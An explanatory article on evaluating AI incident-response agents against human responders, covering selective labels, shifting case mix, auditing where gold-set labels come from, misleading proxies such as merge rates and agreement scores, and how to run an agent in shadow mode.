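# Evaluating AI agents against human decisions when deployment changes which outcomes are observed

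## What is compared and how outcomes come to be observed

Incident response means finding out why a computer system has failed, or whether someone is attacking it, and then fixing the problem. Companies that run online services keep engineers on call for this day and night. Many now give part of the work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to search logs, read code and, in some deployments, restart a server or undo a software release without human approval.

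Before trusting such an agent, an organisation wants to know whether it does the job as well as people do. The usual test counts how often the agent reaches the same answers as a gold set, a collection of past incidents with accepted answers. Those answers come from human investigations. Once the agent starts handling incidents itself, people investigate fewer of them, and the ones they still investigate differ from those they used to see, so deployment changes the evidence available for evaluating the agent. Lenders, doctors and child-protection agencies faced versions of this problem earlier, and many of the methods for dealing with it come from research on their decisions.

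### From alert to written review

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because responses from one of Kiro's models were stalling halfway. Monitoring software opened a ticket that recorded the time and the symptom. An agent then did the triage, a quick check of whether the alarm was real, what had broken and who was affected, and went straight on to investigate by testing rival explanations against the logs. Kiro's software logs every step the agent takes, and each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it. The diagnosis reached the ticket after 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The on-call engineer read it, considered the judgement call it left open and typed one sentence saying what to do.

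The next step is mitigation, which means stopping the harm, for example by rolling back a release or adding servers. It leaves a change record and the system's readings from the minutes afterwards. The written review, or post-mortem, explains what went wrong and why, and an evaluator looking for the accepted cause will usually start there. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a troubleshooting agent for cloud databases and reports that incident tickets at Microsoft hold engineers' notes, diagnostic queries and their output, and a summary of the resolution. The whole sequence of observations, queries and actions for one incident is called its trajectory.

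How much of this record exists depends on triage. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a sample rule under which the agent that watches the company's own build and test systems pages the engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release window, and otherwise writes the alert into a notes file. An alert that wakes the engineer may put hours of queries, a fix and a review on record, while one in the notes file leaves a line of text and perhaps nobody investigates its cause.

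### Human-alone, human-with-agent, agent-alone

An evaluation may compare three ways of deciding. In the human-alone arrangement, responders decide without seeing any agent's output. In the human-with-agent arrangement, the agent investigates or advises and a person decides, as at Kiro. In the agent-alone arrangement, the agent decides and acts without prior approval. A company's figures for "the agent" can describe either of the last two, so it is worth checking which. For example, a Microsoft agent that GeekWire reported on in 2026 diagnoses faults but leaves people to restart a resource or change a setting, so a success rate for that product describes the agent and the people together.

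D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, distinguishes human and AI decision-makers by what an evaluator can observe about them. A human decision is live, so it has consequences, but it can't be rerun. An engineer who has read the agent's brief can't go back and assess the incident without it, and some of what shaped her decision, such as a colleague's remark or a hunch about a flaky sensor, was never recorded. The decisions of an AI system on standby have no consequences, but an evaluator can run the system on any past case and knows exactly what information it used.

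Once an agent is deployed to handle incidents alone, it becomes the live system for those incidents, and human-alone becomes the system with no results. Replay cannot fill that gap. An organisation that keeps its data can run an agent on this month's incidents later, but if people do not investigate those incidents now, it cannot find out later what they would have decided.

### What counts as success

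Evaluators use at least three standards: agreement with the human's decision, identification of the true cause, and the result of the action taken. Agreement is the easiest to measure, but even in ordinary incidents an agent can meet one standard and fail another.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk from March 2026, Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running, describes a New Year's Eve when one of the Claude models began returning internal errors. He asked Claude to take a look. It traced the errors to image-processing code, then found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images and that roughly 4,000 accounts, most of them still dormant, had appeared in the same pattern. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says that he would have filed a bug for another team and left it there. Scoring the agent by its agreement with that decision would have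 counted against it, even though it got further than he would have.

An action can also appear to work while the cause of the problem stays unknown. When a rollback is easy, Palcuie recommends trying it and watching whether the errors fall. This is sensible, but several explanations may remain possible even after the service recovers.

Published scores mix the standards. Zhu and colleagues at Microsoft built their agent's map of known problems from more than 1,300 past incidents and tested it on 61 others. They report that the agent reached a mitigation in over 90% of these, and that an average of 2.39 of its actions per incident matched an expert's. The matched actions measure agreement. The test incidents were already over, so the 90% presumably means that the agent arrived at a suitable fix, which is weaker evidence than someone applying the fix and seeing it work.

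The human decision should not automatically be treated as correct either. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied the workers who answer child-maltreatment hotlines and decide which calls warrant a home visit. They do not treat these decisions as a gold standard, because the decisions involve great uncertainty and are often mistaken. They are equally wary of recorded outcomes. The deployed models in that field predict whether a child will enter foster care, but the hotline worker must judge whether the child is at risk, and many children at risk never enter care. Similarly, an error rate that returns to normal is only a proxy for a repaired fault.

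Even a perfectly measured outcome is a poor guide to whether a single decision was good. Helzner (2026) argues in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that how a choice turns out depends partly on luck. An outcome may also reflect information that the decision-maker did not have. Suppose the evidence on an alert supports a 1% chance of a real intrusion. Investigating takes one hour and would catch the intrusion in time, while missing it would lead to 1,000 hours of repair. Closing the alert without investigating is a bad decision because it leads to an expected ten hours of repair to save one hour of work, yet it will turn out well 99% of the time. Over many thousands of alerts, the average time spent on repairs would show that closing them is a mistake. But in a sample of 60 such alerts, there is about a 55% chance that none conceals an intrusion, in which case a responder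 who closed them all would have a flawless record.

### The alert that nobody opened

For a single alert, let $X$ be everything on record when it fires, and let $D$ be the decision, with $D=1$ if someone investigates and $D=0$ if someone closes it unexamined. Let $Y$ be 1 if there was a real fault behind the alert and 0 if not. Let $H(1)$ be the damage that would follow if someone investigated, and $H(0)$ the damage if nobody did. Statisticians call $H(1)$ and $H(0)$ potential outcomes. Both are defined before anyone decides, but only one ever happens. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole account of automated decisions on this notation, but writes the outcomes as $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$.

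If the responder closes the alert, $H(0)$ happens, $H(1)$ does not, and $Y$ stays unknown unless the fault grows severe enough to set off another alarm. A later investigation could still recover $Y$ if the logs survive, because $Y$ is a fact about the past. It cannot recover $H(1)$, which is the result of an action nobody took. An evaluator interested in causes can therefore fill in some of the missing data later, but one interested in results has to estimate $H(1)$.

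The notation also assumes that what happens after one alert does not depend on decisions about other alerts. This may not hold during incidents, because one fault can trigger many alerts. Somarouthu's team had to build a shared tracker so that ten agents looking at the same fault would file one escalation instead of ten. Counting incidents instead of alerts reduces this dependence.

Selective labels are outcomes that the record contains only for cases in which an earlier decision allowed someone to see them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits the formal treatment in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and points to a close relative that medicine has long known as verification bias: estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only selected patients go on to the definitive examination. In the notation above, the evaluator wants

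$$P(Y \mid X),$$

the chance that an alert with these features is real. Investigated alerts supply

$$P(Y \mid X, D=1),$$

the chance that it is real given that somebody thought it worth opening.

The two quantities are equal if responders chose which alerts to open using only $X$, or at random, because the opened alerts are then a fair sample of all alerts with the same $X$. But responders usually know more than the record shows. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this unrecorded information $U$ and shows that when both the decision and the truth depend on $U$, adjusting for $X$ alone does not remove the bias.

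In an invented example, 1,000 alerts look identical in the record, but the responders know from office chat that most of them coincide with a planned load test. They open the 200 that don't, and 120 of those are real. They close the other 800 without learning that 40 of them are real. The share of real faults is therefore 60% in the gold set but 16% (160 in 1,000) across all the alerts. An agent that called every such alert real would score 60% on the gold set and 16% in service.

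The same records can also make a good agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent picks out the 40 real faults among the closed alerts. No label exists to confirm any of them, and if the ticketing system files closed alerts as harmless, all 40 count as false alarms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as a product, $Y = ZY^*$, where $Y^*$ is the truth and $Z$ is 1 only if someone observed it. The product is zero both for an alert that an engineer examined and found harmless and for one that no one opened. Keeping $Z$ in its own column is an easy precaution that distinguishes the two cases.

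When an agent and a human disagree, whether the outcome is observed can depend on what the human decided. D'Amour recalls helping a small-loans company test an AI system against its loan officers' records. Where an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, repayment data showed who was right. Where the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment data. For alerts, this means that an evaluator can check an agent's decision to close an alert that humans opened, but not its decision to open one that humans closed. De-Arteaga and colleagues add an extreme case. If experts always screen out a certain kind of call, the data contain no outcomes for that kind, so statistical corrections that reweight the observed cases cannot make up for the missing ones.

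### Three effects of deployment

All of that holds before any agent goes live. Deployment then does three further things to the data, and they call for different remedies.

Deploying an agent reduces the number of human labels. If the agent handles half the incidents, human labels accumulate half as fast, and the margin of error on any estimate from a month of those labels widens by about 40%.

Deployment changes the case mix, the proportions of different kinds of incident in the set. Agents tend to get the routine work, and this can harm a comparison more than the smaller number of incidents does. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 incidents a month, 700 routine and 300 hard, and humans are slightly better than the agent at both. The organisation gives the agent 500 of the routine ones.

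| Share resolved correctly | Humans | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine incidents | 90% | 88% |
| Hard incidents | 50% | 45% |
| All 1,000, if one side handled everything | 78% | 75% |
| Only the incidents each side handles after deployment | 66% | 88% |

A dashboard would show the agent ahead by 22 points when it is actually three points behind. An evaluator could also underestimate the agent by scoring it on the 500 incidents that humans still investigate, where it gets 62%, rather than on the full range, where it would get 75%.

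Deployment also changes what the humans do. Liu and colleagues describe introducing a predictive system as a policy change in how decision-makers operate, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that decision aids shift the criteria people apply. This can easily happen in on-call work. At Anthropic, by the company's account, Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. An engineer who starts from that report is no longer an independent check on it, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it was before. Over time, people may also lose the skill to investigate unaided.

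### Agents on call in late 2026

These effects already matter in practice. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched an on-call version on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 50% of incidents end to end at one customer, the investment platform AngelList, and that it deals with thousands of production alerts a day across customers. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), published on 2 December, describes a product from the start-up NeuBird that makes an agent the incident commander and calls in people when human judgement is needed.

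These are the vendors' own accounts, and their numbers need careful interpretation. Cognition does not say how many incidents AngelList had, over what period, or who confirmed that the agent's half ended well. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), published in August, reports that the company's reliability agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services and resolved "up to 50%" without human intervention, which is a maximum, not an average. In March Microsoft had counted more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated" by the agent, and in April it used the same figure for incidents "handled autonomously". Half of 1.5 million would be over twenty times that. Growth may account for much of the difference, but a looser definition of an incident, or of resolving one, would also raise the count, and Microsoft's announcements do not include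 enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

Palcuie's talk is the best counterevidence, partly because his employer, Anthropic, has every reason to claim more. He says Claude has not replaced the company's on-call engineers. He considers it superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at interpreting it. In a recurring failure he describes, Claude's servers lose a cache of intermediate results and must recompute many prompts, so the request count roughly doubles just as errors appear. Each time he asked, Claude mistook the increase for a surge in demand and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times, but he thinks a new colleague would have believed it.

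Models have improved since March, and Anthropic's build-systems team now reports that Claude delivers its first analysis a median of 14 minutes into an incident and, in the fastest cases, names the root cause within four minutes. But in October, Rachleff and colleagues acknowledged in their product announcement that agents still stop at the first plausible root cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. They have added a second agent to check the first one's reasoning for errors such as mistaking correlation for causation. If an agent working alone stops too early and applies a fix that happens to work, the ticket closes with the wrong cause recorded, and there is no human investigation that could reveal the error.

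## Checking where the reference labels come from

A ticket closed with the wrong cause can later enter the gold set as a correct answer. Scoring against that label penalizes an agent that names the true cause and rewards one that repeats the mistake. An evaluator should find out how each label was produced before scoring anything. This mostly means reading tickets and access logs, and requires little statistics.

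### What to record for each label

The audit adds four entries to every case in the gold set: who handled the incident, who established the cause, whether that person had seen the agent's output, and why the case was included. If nobody can tell, the entry should be "unknown", because people who filter the spreadsheet later tend to treat a blank as a "no".

The entry for who handled the incident is human-alone, human-with-agent or agent-alone. The name on the ticket isn't enough to determine which applies, because an engineer who spent three hours in the logs and one who approved the agent's diagnosis after ten seconds can both be listed as the person who resolved the incident.

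The person who responded to a failure may not be the one who established its cause. For example, an on-call engineer rolls back a release at night, and a colleague writes the review on Thursday. It helps to record the colleague's evidence, because a reproduced fault is better evidence than an error rate that fell after a restart. It also helps to record the date of the conclusion, because people revise causes. Alba, in *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right*, describes a revised cause at Mendral, a company whose agents diagnose failures in the automatic building and testing of customers' code. With 90% confidence, the agent attributed a series of failures to a script's broken import, which filled the logs with warnings. Eight days later, an automatic re-investigation found that the warning appeared exactly 52 times in every job, including the jobs that passed. The machines running the tests had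 lost contact with the server, probably because they ran out of memory. A gold set copied from the tickets in the first week would contain the wrong cause. The correction also came from the agent, so recording a human as its source would be a mistake.

Medical researchers have identified biases that arise when the reference answer depends on the test under study. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes diagnostic review bias, in which a specialist who knows that the new test was positive searches the reference scan more carefully for disease. An engineer who opens the logs to look for the fault the agent named risks the same bias. In incorporation bias, the new test is part of the reference standard, which makes its measured accuracy too high. Pasting the agent's summary into a post-mortem creates this problem.

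Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions can change a reference set. They had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes from a fixed list. Some saw tags suggested by a language model and others saw none, and a tag counted as correct if at least three of five workers chose it. Workers who saw the suggestions adopted many of them, and the model scored significantly higher when those workers' tags were the answer key. These workers were also more confident, but no faster. The effect on engineers may be smaller, because finding a fault leaves less room for opinion than tagging themes does. But naming a root cause often means deciding where to stop in a chain of events, and a plausible suggestion can easily influence that decision.

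Labels from people who saw the agent's output can stay in the set, but the evaluator should score the agent separately on those labels and on the independent labels. A higher score on the labels from people who saw the output suggests that it influenced them, unless those incidents were easier.

A case may have entered the set because an alarm crossed the paging threshold, the agent asked for help, a customer complained or a random draw picked it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that when people are more likely to check positive results, sensitivity (the share of real cases that the test catches) comes out too high and specificity (the share of harmless cases that it clears) comes out too low.

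Suppose an agent screens 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real threats, and flags 80 of the threats and 90 of the harmless alerts. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Analysts investigate every flagged alert but only a tenth of the rest, so they see 2 of the 20 threats it missed and 81 of the 810 harmless alerts it cleared. On the investigated alerts, its sensitivity is 80 out of 82, or 98%, and its specificity is 81 out of 171, or 47%.

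These four entries resemble questions that reviewers of medical tests have asked for years. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* asks whether a study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, whether all patients received a reference standard, and whether the people who interpreted that standard knew the new test's result. A revised tool, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. It has reviewers define the ideal trial, draw a flow diagram of the actual study, and judge the risk of bias separately for each accuracy estimate. Evaluators of agents should copy that last step, since the same gold set may be adequate for a claim about routine incidents but useless for one about novel incidents.

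### Coverage and case mix by month

Coverage is the share of all incidents whose cause a human established. The evaluator should calculate it every month, together with the case mix of the labelled incidents and of all incidents. The denominator must include incidents that the agent closed alone and those that nobody resolved. If coverage falls, or the two case mixes become less similar, a change in the agent's score may come from a change in which incidents are labelled rather than a change in the agent's performance.

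Microsoft's GUIDE dataset shows how hard it can be to judge coverage from the labelled cases alone. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a public collection of one million security incidents from about 6,100 organisations over two weeks. Customers' own analysts graded each incident as a true positive (a real threat), a false positive or a benign positive (merely informational).

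Every incident in GUIDE has an analyst label. But Microsoft's training pipeline drops incidents that have no grade, and the region GUIDE comes from logged 4.7 million incidents in two weeks. If GUIDE covers the same two weeks, its labelled incidents make up about 21% of the total. The share analysts graded would be higher if Microsoft released only some of the graded incidents. Labels for remedial actions are much rarer, covering 26,000 of 1.6 million alerts, or 1.6%.

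The missing incidents are unlikely to resemble the graded ones. The paper acknowledges that analysts do not grade all types of incident and grading habits vary widely between organisations. A model's score on GUIDE therefore measures how well it reproduces analysts' grades on the incidents they chose to grade. Many incidents are never graded. Freitas and Gharib (2026) report in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, based on internal measurements, that organisations can see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them.

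### When the agent chooses which incidents people see

An agent that escalates difficult incidents to people also determines which incidents get human labels. In a hypothetical month, an organisation has 1,000 incidents, 800 routine and 200 novel. The agent and the human responders would each diagnose 88% of the 1,000 correctly. The agent escalates 250 incidents and handles the other 750 alone, but it records its own diagnosis for every incident.

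| | Routine | Novel | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Escalated to humans | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Agent's diagnosis right, among the escalated | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Handled by the agent alone | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Agent's diagnosis right, among those it handled alone | 685 | 45 | 730 |

Only the escalated incidents have human labels, so the evaluator doesn't know the numbers in the bottom row. Assuming for now that the labels are all correct, the agent is right on 150 of the 250 labelled incidents, or 60%, which is 28 points below its true accuracy.

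The monthly check would catch part of the problem. Coverage is 25%, and novel incidents make up 60% of the labelled set but only 20% of the month's incidents. The obvious repair is to reweight by type. The agent is right on 75% of the escalated routine incidents and 50% of the escalated novel ones, and weighting these by the true case mix gives

$$0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 70\%.$$

This is still 18 points too low. Let $T$ be the type of incident, let $E=1$ if the agent escalated it, and let $C=1$ if the agent's diagnosis was correct. The reweighted score is

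$$\sum_t P(T=t)\,P(C=1 \mid T=t, E=1).$$

The reweighted accuracy equals the agent's true accuracy if, within each type, the agent is right equally often on the incidents it escalates and the ones it keeps. That would hold if a rota sent every eighth routine incident to a person. But this agent escalates the incidents it is unsure about, and it is right on 75% of the routine incidents it escalates and 98% of those it keeps. Reweighting corrects the proportions of routine and novel incidents, but it still uses accuracy on the hardest routine incidents to estimate accuracy on all routine incidents.

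Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, analyse a closely related problem. Their classifier declines to answer when it is unsure, and the evaluator wants to know how accurate it would have been if it had answered every time. They show that this requires two conditions. The first is that answers are missing at random, which means that, given the input, whether the classifier abstained carries no further information about whether it would have been right. The second is positivity, which means that the classifier has some chance of answering on every input. If it always abstains on certain inputs, the data can't show how accurate it would have been on them.

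With an incident agent, the pattern is reversed, since labels exist for the incidents it escalates and are missing for those it keeps. The same two conditions apply. Adjusting for incident type alone is too coarse to satisfy missingness at random, because the agent's uncertainty varies within each type. An evaluator could also adjust for the agent's confidence score. But if the agent escalates only incidents below 80% confidence, no incident above 80% has a human label, so positivity fails. The adjustment then can't work unless people also receive some of the confident cases, ideally by random assignment.

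The reweighted figure can also overstate the agent's accuracy. An agent that judges its own reliability poorly might be right on only 500 of the 750 incidents it keeps, which would make its overall accuracy 65%. The evaluator would still have the same 250 labels and the same scores of 60% and 70%.

The human score is uninformative because the humans wrote the labels. If the correct answer for an incident is defined as whatever the responder concluded, responders score 100% no matter how often they are wrong. In this example, a dashboard would show humans 40 points ahead of the agent when the two are equally accurate.

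Human mistakes also distort the agent's score. Suppose that, of the 250 escalated incidents, the responders are right on 200 and the agent is right on 150, a true score of 60%. If the agent and the responders never err on the same incident, their answers match on only 100 incidents, or 40%. If they err together as often as possible and give the same wrong answers, they match on 200, or 80%.

### Rules for scoring an investigation

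Operators of deployed agents also select cases through their scoring rules. incident.io, which sells software for coordinating incident response, scores its agent only on closed incidents where the responders established a cause and the agent had offered a hypothesis before they did. The grade depends on where the agent's diagnosis would have led a responder who acted on it: 0% for the wrong part of the system, 35% for the right part but the wrong work, 65% for a diagnosis that leads to the fix with one piece missing, and 100% for a complete one.

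Requiring an earlier hypothesis prevents the agent from getting credit for repeating what people had already found. But it also excludes incidents where the responders were faster, so being too slow to be useful doesn't lower the agent's score. The other requirement excludes incidents so hard that nobody found the cause. Suppose a customer has 100 incidents, 60 of them are scored, and the agent gets at least 65% on 48 of those. Its success rate is 80% on the scored incidents, but it may have helped in time in only 48% of all incidents.

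The timing rule also means that the scored incidents are exactly those in which responders could have read the agent's answer before settling on their own, because the agent posts its current theory in the incident channel while people are still working. The company also acknowledges that people sometimes stop investigating once they have contained an incident. Where their account leaves something out, the agent gets the benefit of the doubt, so a less thorough human investigation can produce a higher score.

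Datadog, a monitoring company, evaluates its agent against labels that the agent helps write. According to Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, each label consists of a root cause and a snapshot of the signals available at the time. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) Datadog's engineers first wrote labels by hand from the company's own alerts but could not produce enough of them. Now, when a customer comments on one of the agent's investigations, the agent combines the comment with its own findings to draft a full causal account. Reviewers then validate these accounts, and the system flags any with confidence scores below a threshold. The new process increased the rate of label creation by an order of magnitude, and the agent's help cut validation time per label by more than 95% in a week.

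For such a case, the audit would record that an agent helped write the cause, that a customer had seen the agent's output, and that a customer's comment led to the case's inclusion. This is close to incorporation bias. Datadog did compare the agent's accounts with human judgements, which is necessary whenever a model acts as judge, but Barton gives no figures from those studies.

Barton is more open about a problem with the early snapshots, which held only signals connected to the fault and so made the agent look more accurate than it was in real investigations. Datadog's engineers added unrelated services and background errors, and had to discard many old labels because the original telemetry had expired. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of labels by 35%. Barton says the evaluations then began to predict behaviour in production. Losing those labels also changed which incidents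 were tested, which may explain some of the fall in the pass rate.

Datadog also searches negative feedback for the hardest cases. These cases are useful for improving an agent, but they give a poor estimate of how often it succeeds. An evaluator who has recorded why each case entered the set can leave them out of the estimate.

### Feedback, merged fixes and other proxies

Customer feedback covers very little of an agent's work. Over 60 days, Mendral's users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Slack to 70 of 35,305 completed sessions. Alba reports this as 0.14%, but 70 of 35,305 is 0.20%. The discrepancy doesn't affect any conclusion, since almost every session went ungraded either way, but it is a good reason for an audit to keep the raw numbers.

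Microsoft's threat-detection agent, which searches security incidents for malicious activity that existing alerts missed, similarly relies on customer feedback for its reference labels. Customers judged 871 of the 1,088 alerts they graded to be correct, which gives the reported precision of 80.1%. Freitas and Gharib call the feedback sparse and unevenly distributed, and they report that it came from 208 organisations, with the ten most active supplying 23% of the grades. These figures show that a few customers did not dominate the result, and other operators should publish them too. However, they cannot show that graded alerts resemble ungraded ones, and the confidence interval of 77.6% to 82.3% does not account for any difference between the two groups.

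With so few explicit grades, operators use proxies. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the target a decision-maker cares about from the proxy label in the data, and identifies five sources of bias in such labels. One is measurement error, a systematic difference between proxy and target. The other four arise when decisions affect outcomes: the effects of the intervention itself, selective labels, selection bias in who received which decision, and confounding by unrecorded information. An incident's cause doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because the response can't change what originally broke but does determine whether anyone records it.

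Mendral's most plentiful human signal is whether customers merge the code changes its agent proposes. Customers merged 68.3% of the 628 changes they decided on. Alba's team examined the customer with the worst record, who had merged only 1 of 14, and read three of the rejected changes in detail. The agent's diagnosis was correct in all three. In the first, 19 test files were failing because a setting was missing, and the customer rejected the agent's edit but then added the same setting in a different file. In the second, the customer deleted the broken test instead of repairing it. In the third, the customer chose not to make a structural fix, although the failure kept recurring.

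Three cases from one unusual customer are not enough to estimate how often a rejected fix conceals a correct diagnosis, but they show that a merge rate partly reflects taste and spare capacity. The merge rate also covers a selected set of cases. By default, Mendral's agent proposes a change on its own only when its confidence is at least 90%, and the 628 decisions amount to 1.7% of the period's 36,564 investigations. The agent had high confidence in nearly all of these labelled cases, whereas in the invented month the labelled incidents were the ones where its confidence was low.

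Dismissals are just as easy to misread. Alba reports that customers dismissed 42% of the findings the agent gave 90% confidence but only 21% of those it gave 70%, and concludes that the agent is more likely to be wrong when it is more confident. But customers marked only 81 of the roughly 3,200 findings they dismissed as invalid. The others include duplicates and problems that customers decided not to fix. Some of these may also have been wrong, as Alba suspects, but the totals do not show whether errors become more common as confidence rises.

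Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks on a proxy. In outcome cross-validation, the evaluator tests a model on other outcomes that experts consider related to the target. For an incident agent, these might be whether the same failure returned within a month and whether anyone reopened the ticket. An agent that improves on merge rate but not on recurrence may only have learned what customers like. In the oracle test, which comes from earlier work on child-welfare screening, the evaluator asks what would still be worrying if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. A model that perfectly predicted Mendral's merges would account for which file each customer prefers for its settings, and it might still propose retrying an unreliable test instead of removing the fault that makes it unreliable.

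### Agreement with analysts

Agreement with human decisions is also a proxy, and a high rate can mean very little when most cases have the same label. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its Charlotte AI agent agreed with the company's analysts on more than 98% of triage decisions, which classify security alerts as true or false positives. CrowdStrike presents this as evidence of accuracy but does not report what share of the alerts were true positives.

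Suppose 2% are real and the analysts are always right. Among 10,000 alerts, 200 are real threats and 9,800 are not. A program that closes every alert without looking at it agrees with the analysts on 9,800, or 98%, and misses all 200 attacks. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for agreement by chance, exposes this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two deciders kept their rates of closing alerts but decided independently. Both are 98% for the program that closes everything, so $\kappa = 0$. Charlotte is presumably far better than this program, but we can't tell that from the agreement rate alone.

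In 2024, Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues published a full table of decisions for the triage model in Microsoft's guided-response system, covering 9,160 graded incidents from the region that supplied GUIDE. The model matched the analysts' grade on 93% of them. The paper describes the more serious mistake, classifying a real threat as harmless, as rare, at 2.4%, but that is a share of all the incidents. Of the 1,149 that analysts had marked as real threats, the model misclassified 220, or 19%. On the simpler question of whether an incident was a real threat, the model agreed with analysts 96% of the time, while closing every incident would have agreed with them 87% of the time.

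Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence, because the agent would share every mistake the analysts made. This matters particularly for Charlotte, which CrowdStrike trained on millions of real triage decisions. If analysts habitually dismiss a certain kind of intrusion, an agent trained on their decisions will probably learn to dismiss it too, and each intrusion they both miss will count as a success in the agreement rate.

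### Labels made without sight of the agent

Microsoft has also tried a more independent source of labels, for a system that ranks the incidents waiting for an organisation's analysts. In *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) had security researchers review every active incident in the queues of 1,000 customer organisations and pick the 20 most urgent in each. The reviewers did not know the system's scores or any rival method's rankings. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. The team added similar rankings for 9,980 incidents from 499 organisations to GUIDE.

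These labels do better in the audit than any built from feedback, because the reviewers hadn't seen the system's output and cases entered the set by being in the queue, whether or not an analyst had opened them. However, the study excluded organisations with fewer than 50 incidents or fewer than ten kinds of detector. The labels also record how urgently an incident needs attention, not whether it is a real attack or what caused it.

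In the same study, Freitas and colleagues also measured one of the usual signals, how often analysts viewed an incident's details. Analysts did so 5.8% more often for the system's top ten incidents than for the ten that a ranking by severity would have chosen. But they were working from a screen the system had already sorted, and people tend to open what is at the top. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence of engagement and not of an incident's value.

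Blind review is expensive, so the team used the expert rankings only for evaluation, not for training. It also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The ranking system includes weights that reflect the views of Microsoft's security researchers, and adding those weights to the basic method raised its score from 78.6% to 90.3%. If the reviewers also came from Microsoft, as seems likely, some of that increase may reflect shared opinions about what is urgent. Using outside reviewers, or checking later which incidents did damage, would help separate shared opinion from accuracy.

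## Running the agent in shadow mode

The best time to collect human answers that the agent has not influenced is before deployment. In shadow mode, the agent investigates live incidents while responders handle them as usual. The agent cannot act on the systems, and the responders cannot see its conclusions. Each incident yields a human answer and an agent answer to the same problem.

Comparisons without this pairing are hard to interpret. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that a security agent recognised 97.1% of the real threats in its test cases and notes for context that experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90%. The analysts' figure comes from operational data, where they worked under time pressure and with incomplete information. The agent may well be better than the analysts, but the same gap could appear if its test cases were easier than their alerts.

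### Setting up the run

The alarm that pages the engineer should start the agent at the same moment. The agent and the engineer should have the same access to logs, dashboards, source code and runbooks, which are written instructions for handling known faults. If only the engineer can query the customer database, the agent may score poorly just because it lacks that permission. However, the agent shouldn't see what people write about the incident while they are working on it, because an agent working alone wouldn't have those notes.

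Read-only credentials block actions more reliably than an instruction in the prompt. When the agent tries to restart a server, the software around the agent should record the command and the time, and return a message that the command did not run. Even with read-only access, heavy queries may slow an already overloaded database, so the agent needs a limit on how much it can query.

The agent's output must be hidden everywhere responders might encounter it, including outside the incident channel. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an experiment in which 167 security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails ordered by verdict. A second group got the same order with no mention of AI, and a third got a random order. The second group was included because queue order alone can influence people.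 A shadow agent therefore must not sort the queue, set severities or decide whom to page. Its queries should also stay out of any shared search history that a responder might open.

The agent should log each hypothesis with a timestamp, its confidence and the supporting evidence. Before responders first change anything, they should write one line saying what they think is wrong. Otherwise the evaluator will be comparing the agent's hypothesis from ten minutes into the incident with an explanation a colleague wrote in the later review.

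Finally, the evaluator should fix the scoring rule before the first incident. The rule must specify which hypothesis counts, when it is due, how close it must be to the true cause, and how to score an incident where the agent gives no answer. Otherwise, if the agent keeps revising its diagnosis, the evaluator can count whichever guess was right. If the agent makes five independent guesses, each with a 30% chance of being right, at least one will be right in 83% of incidents.

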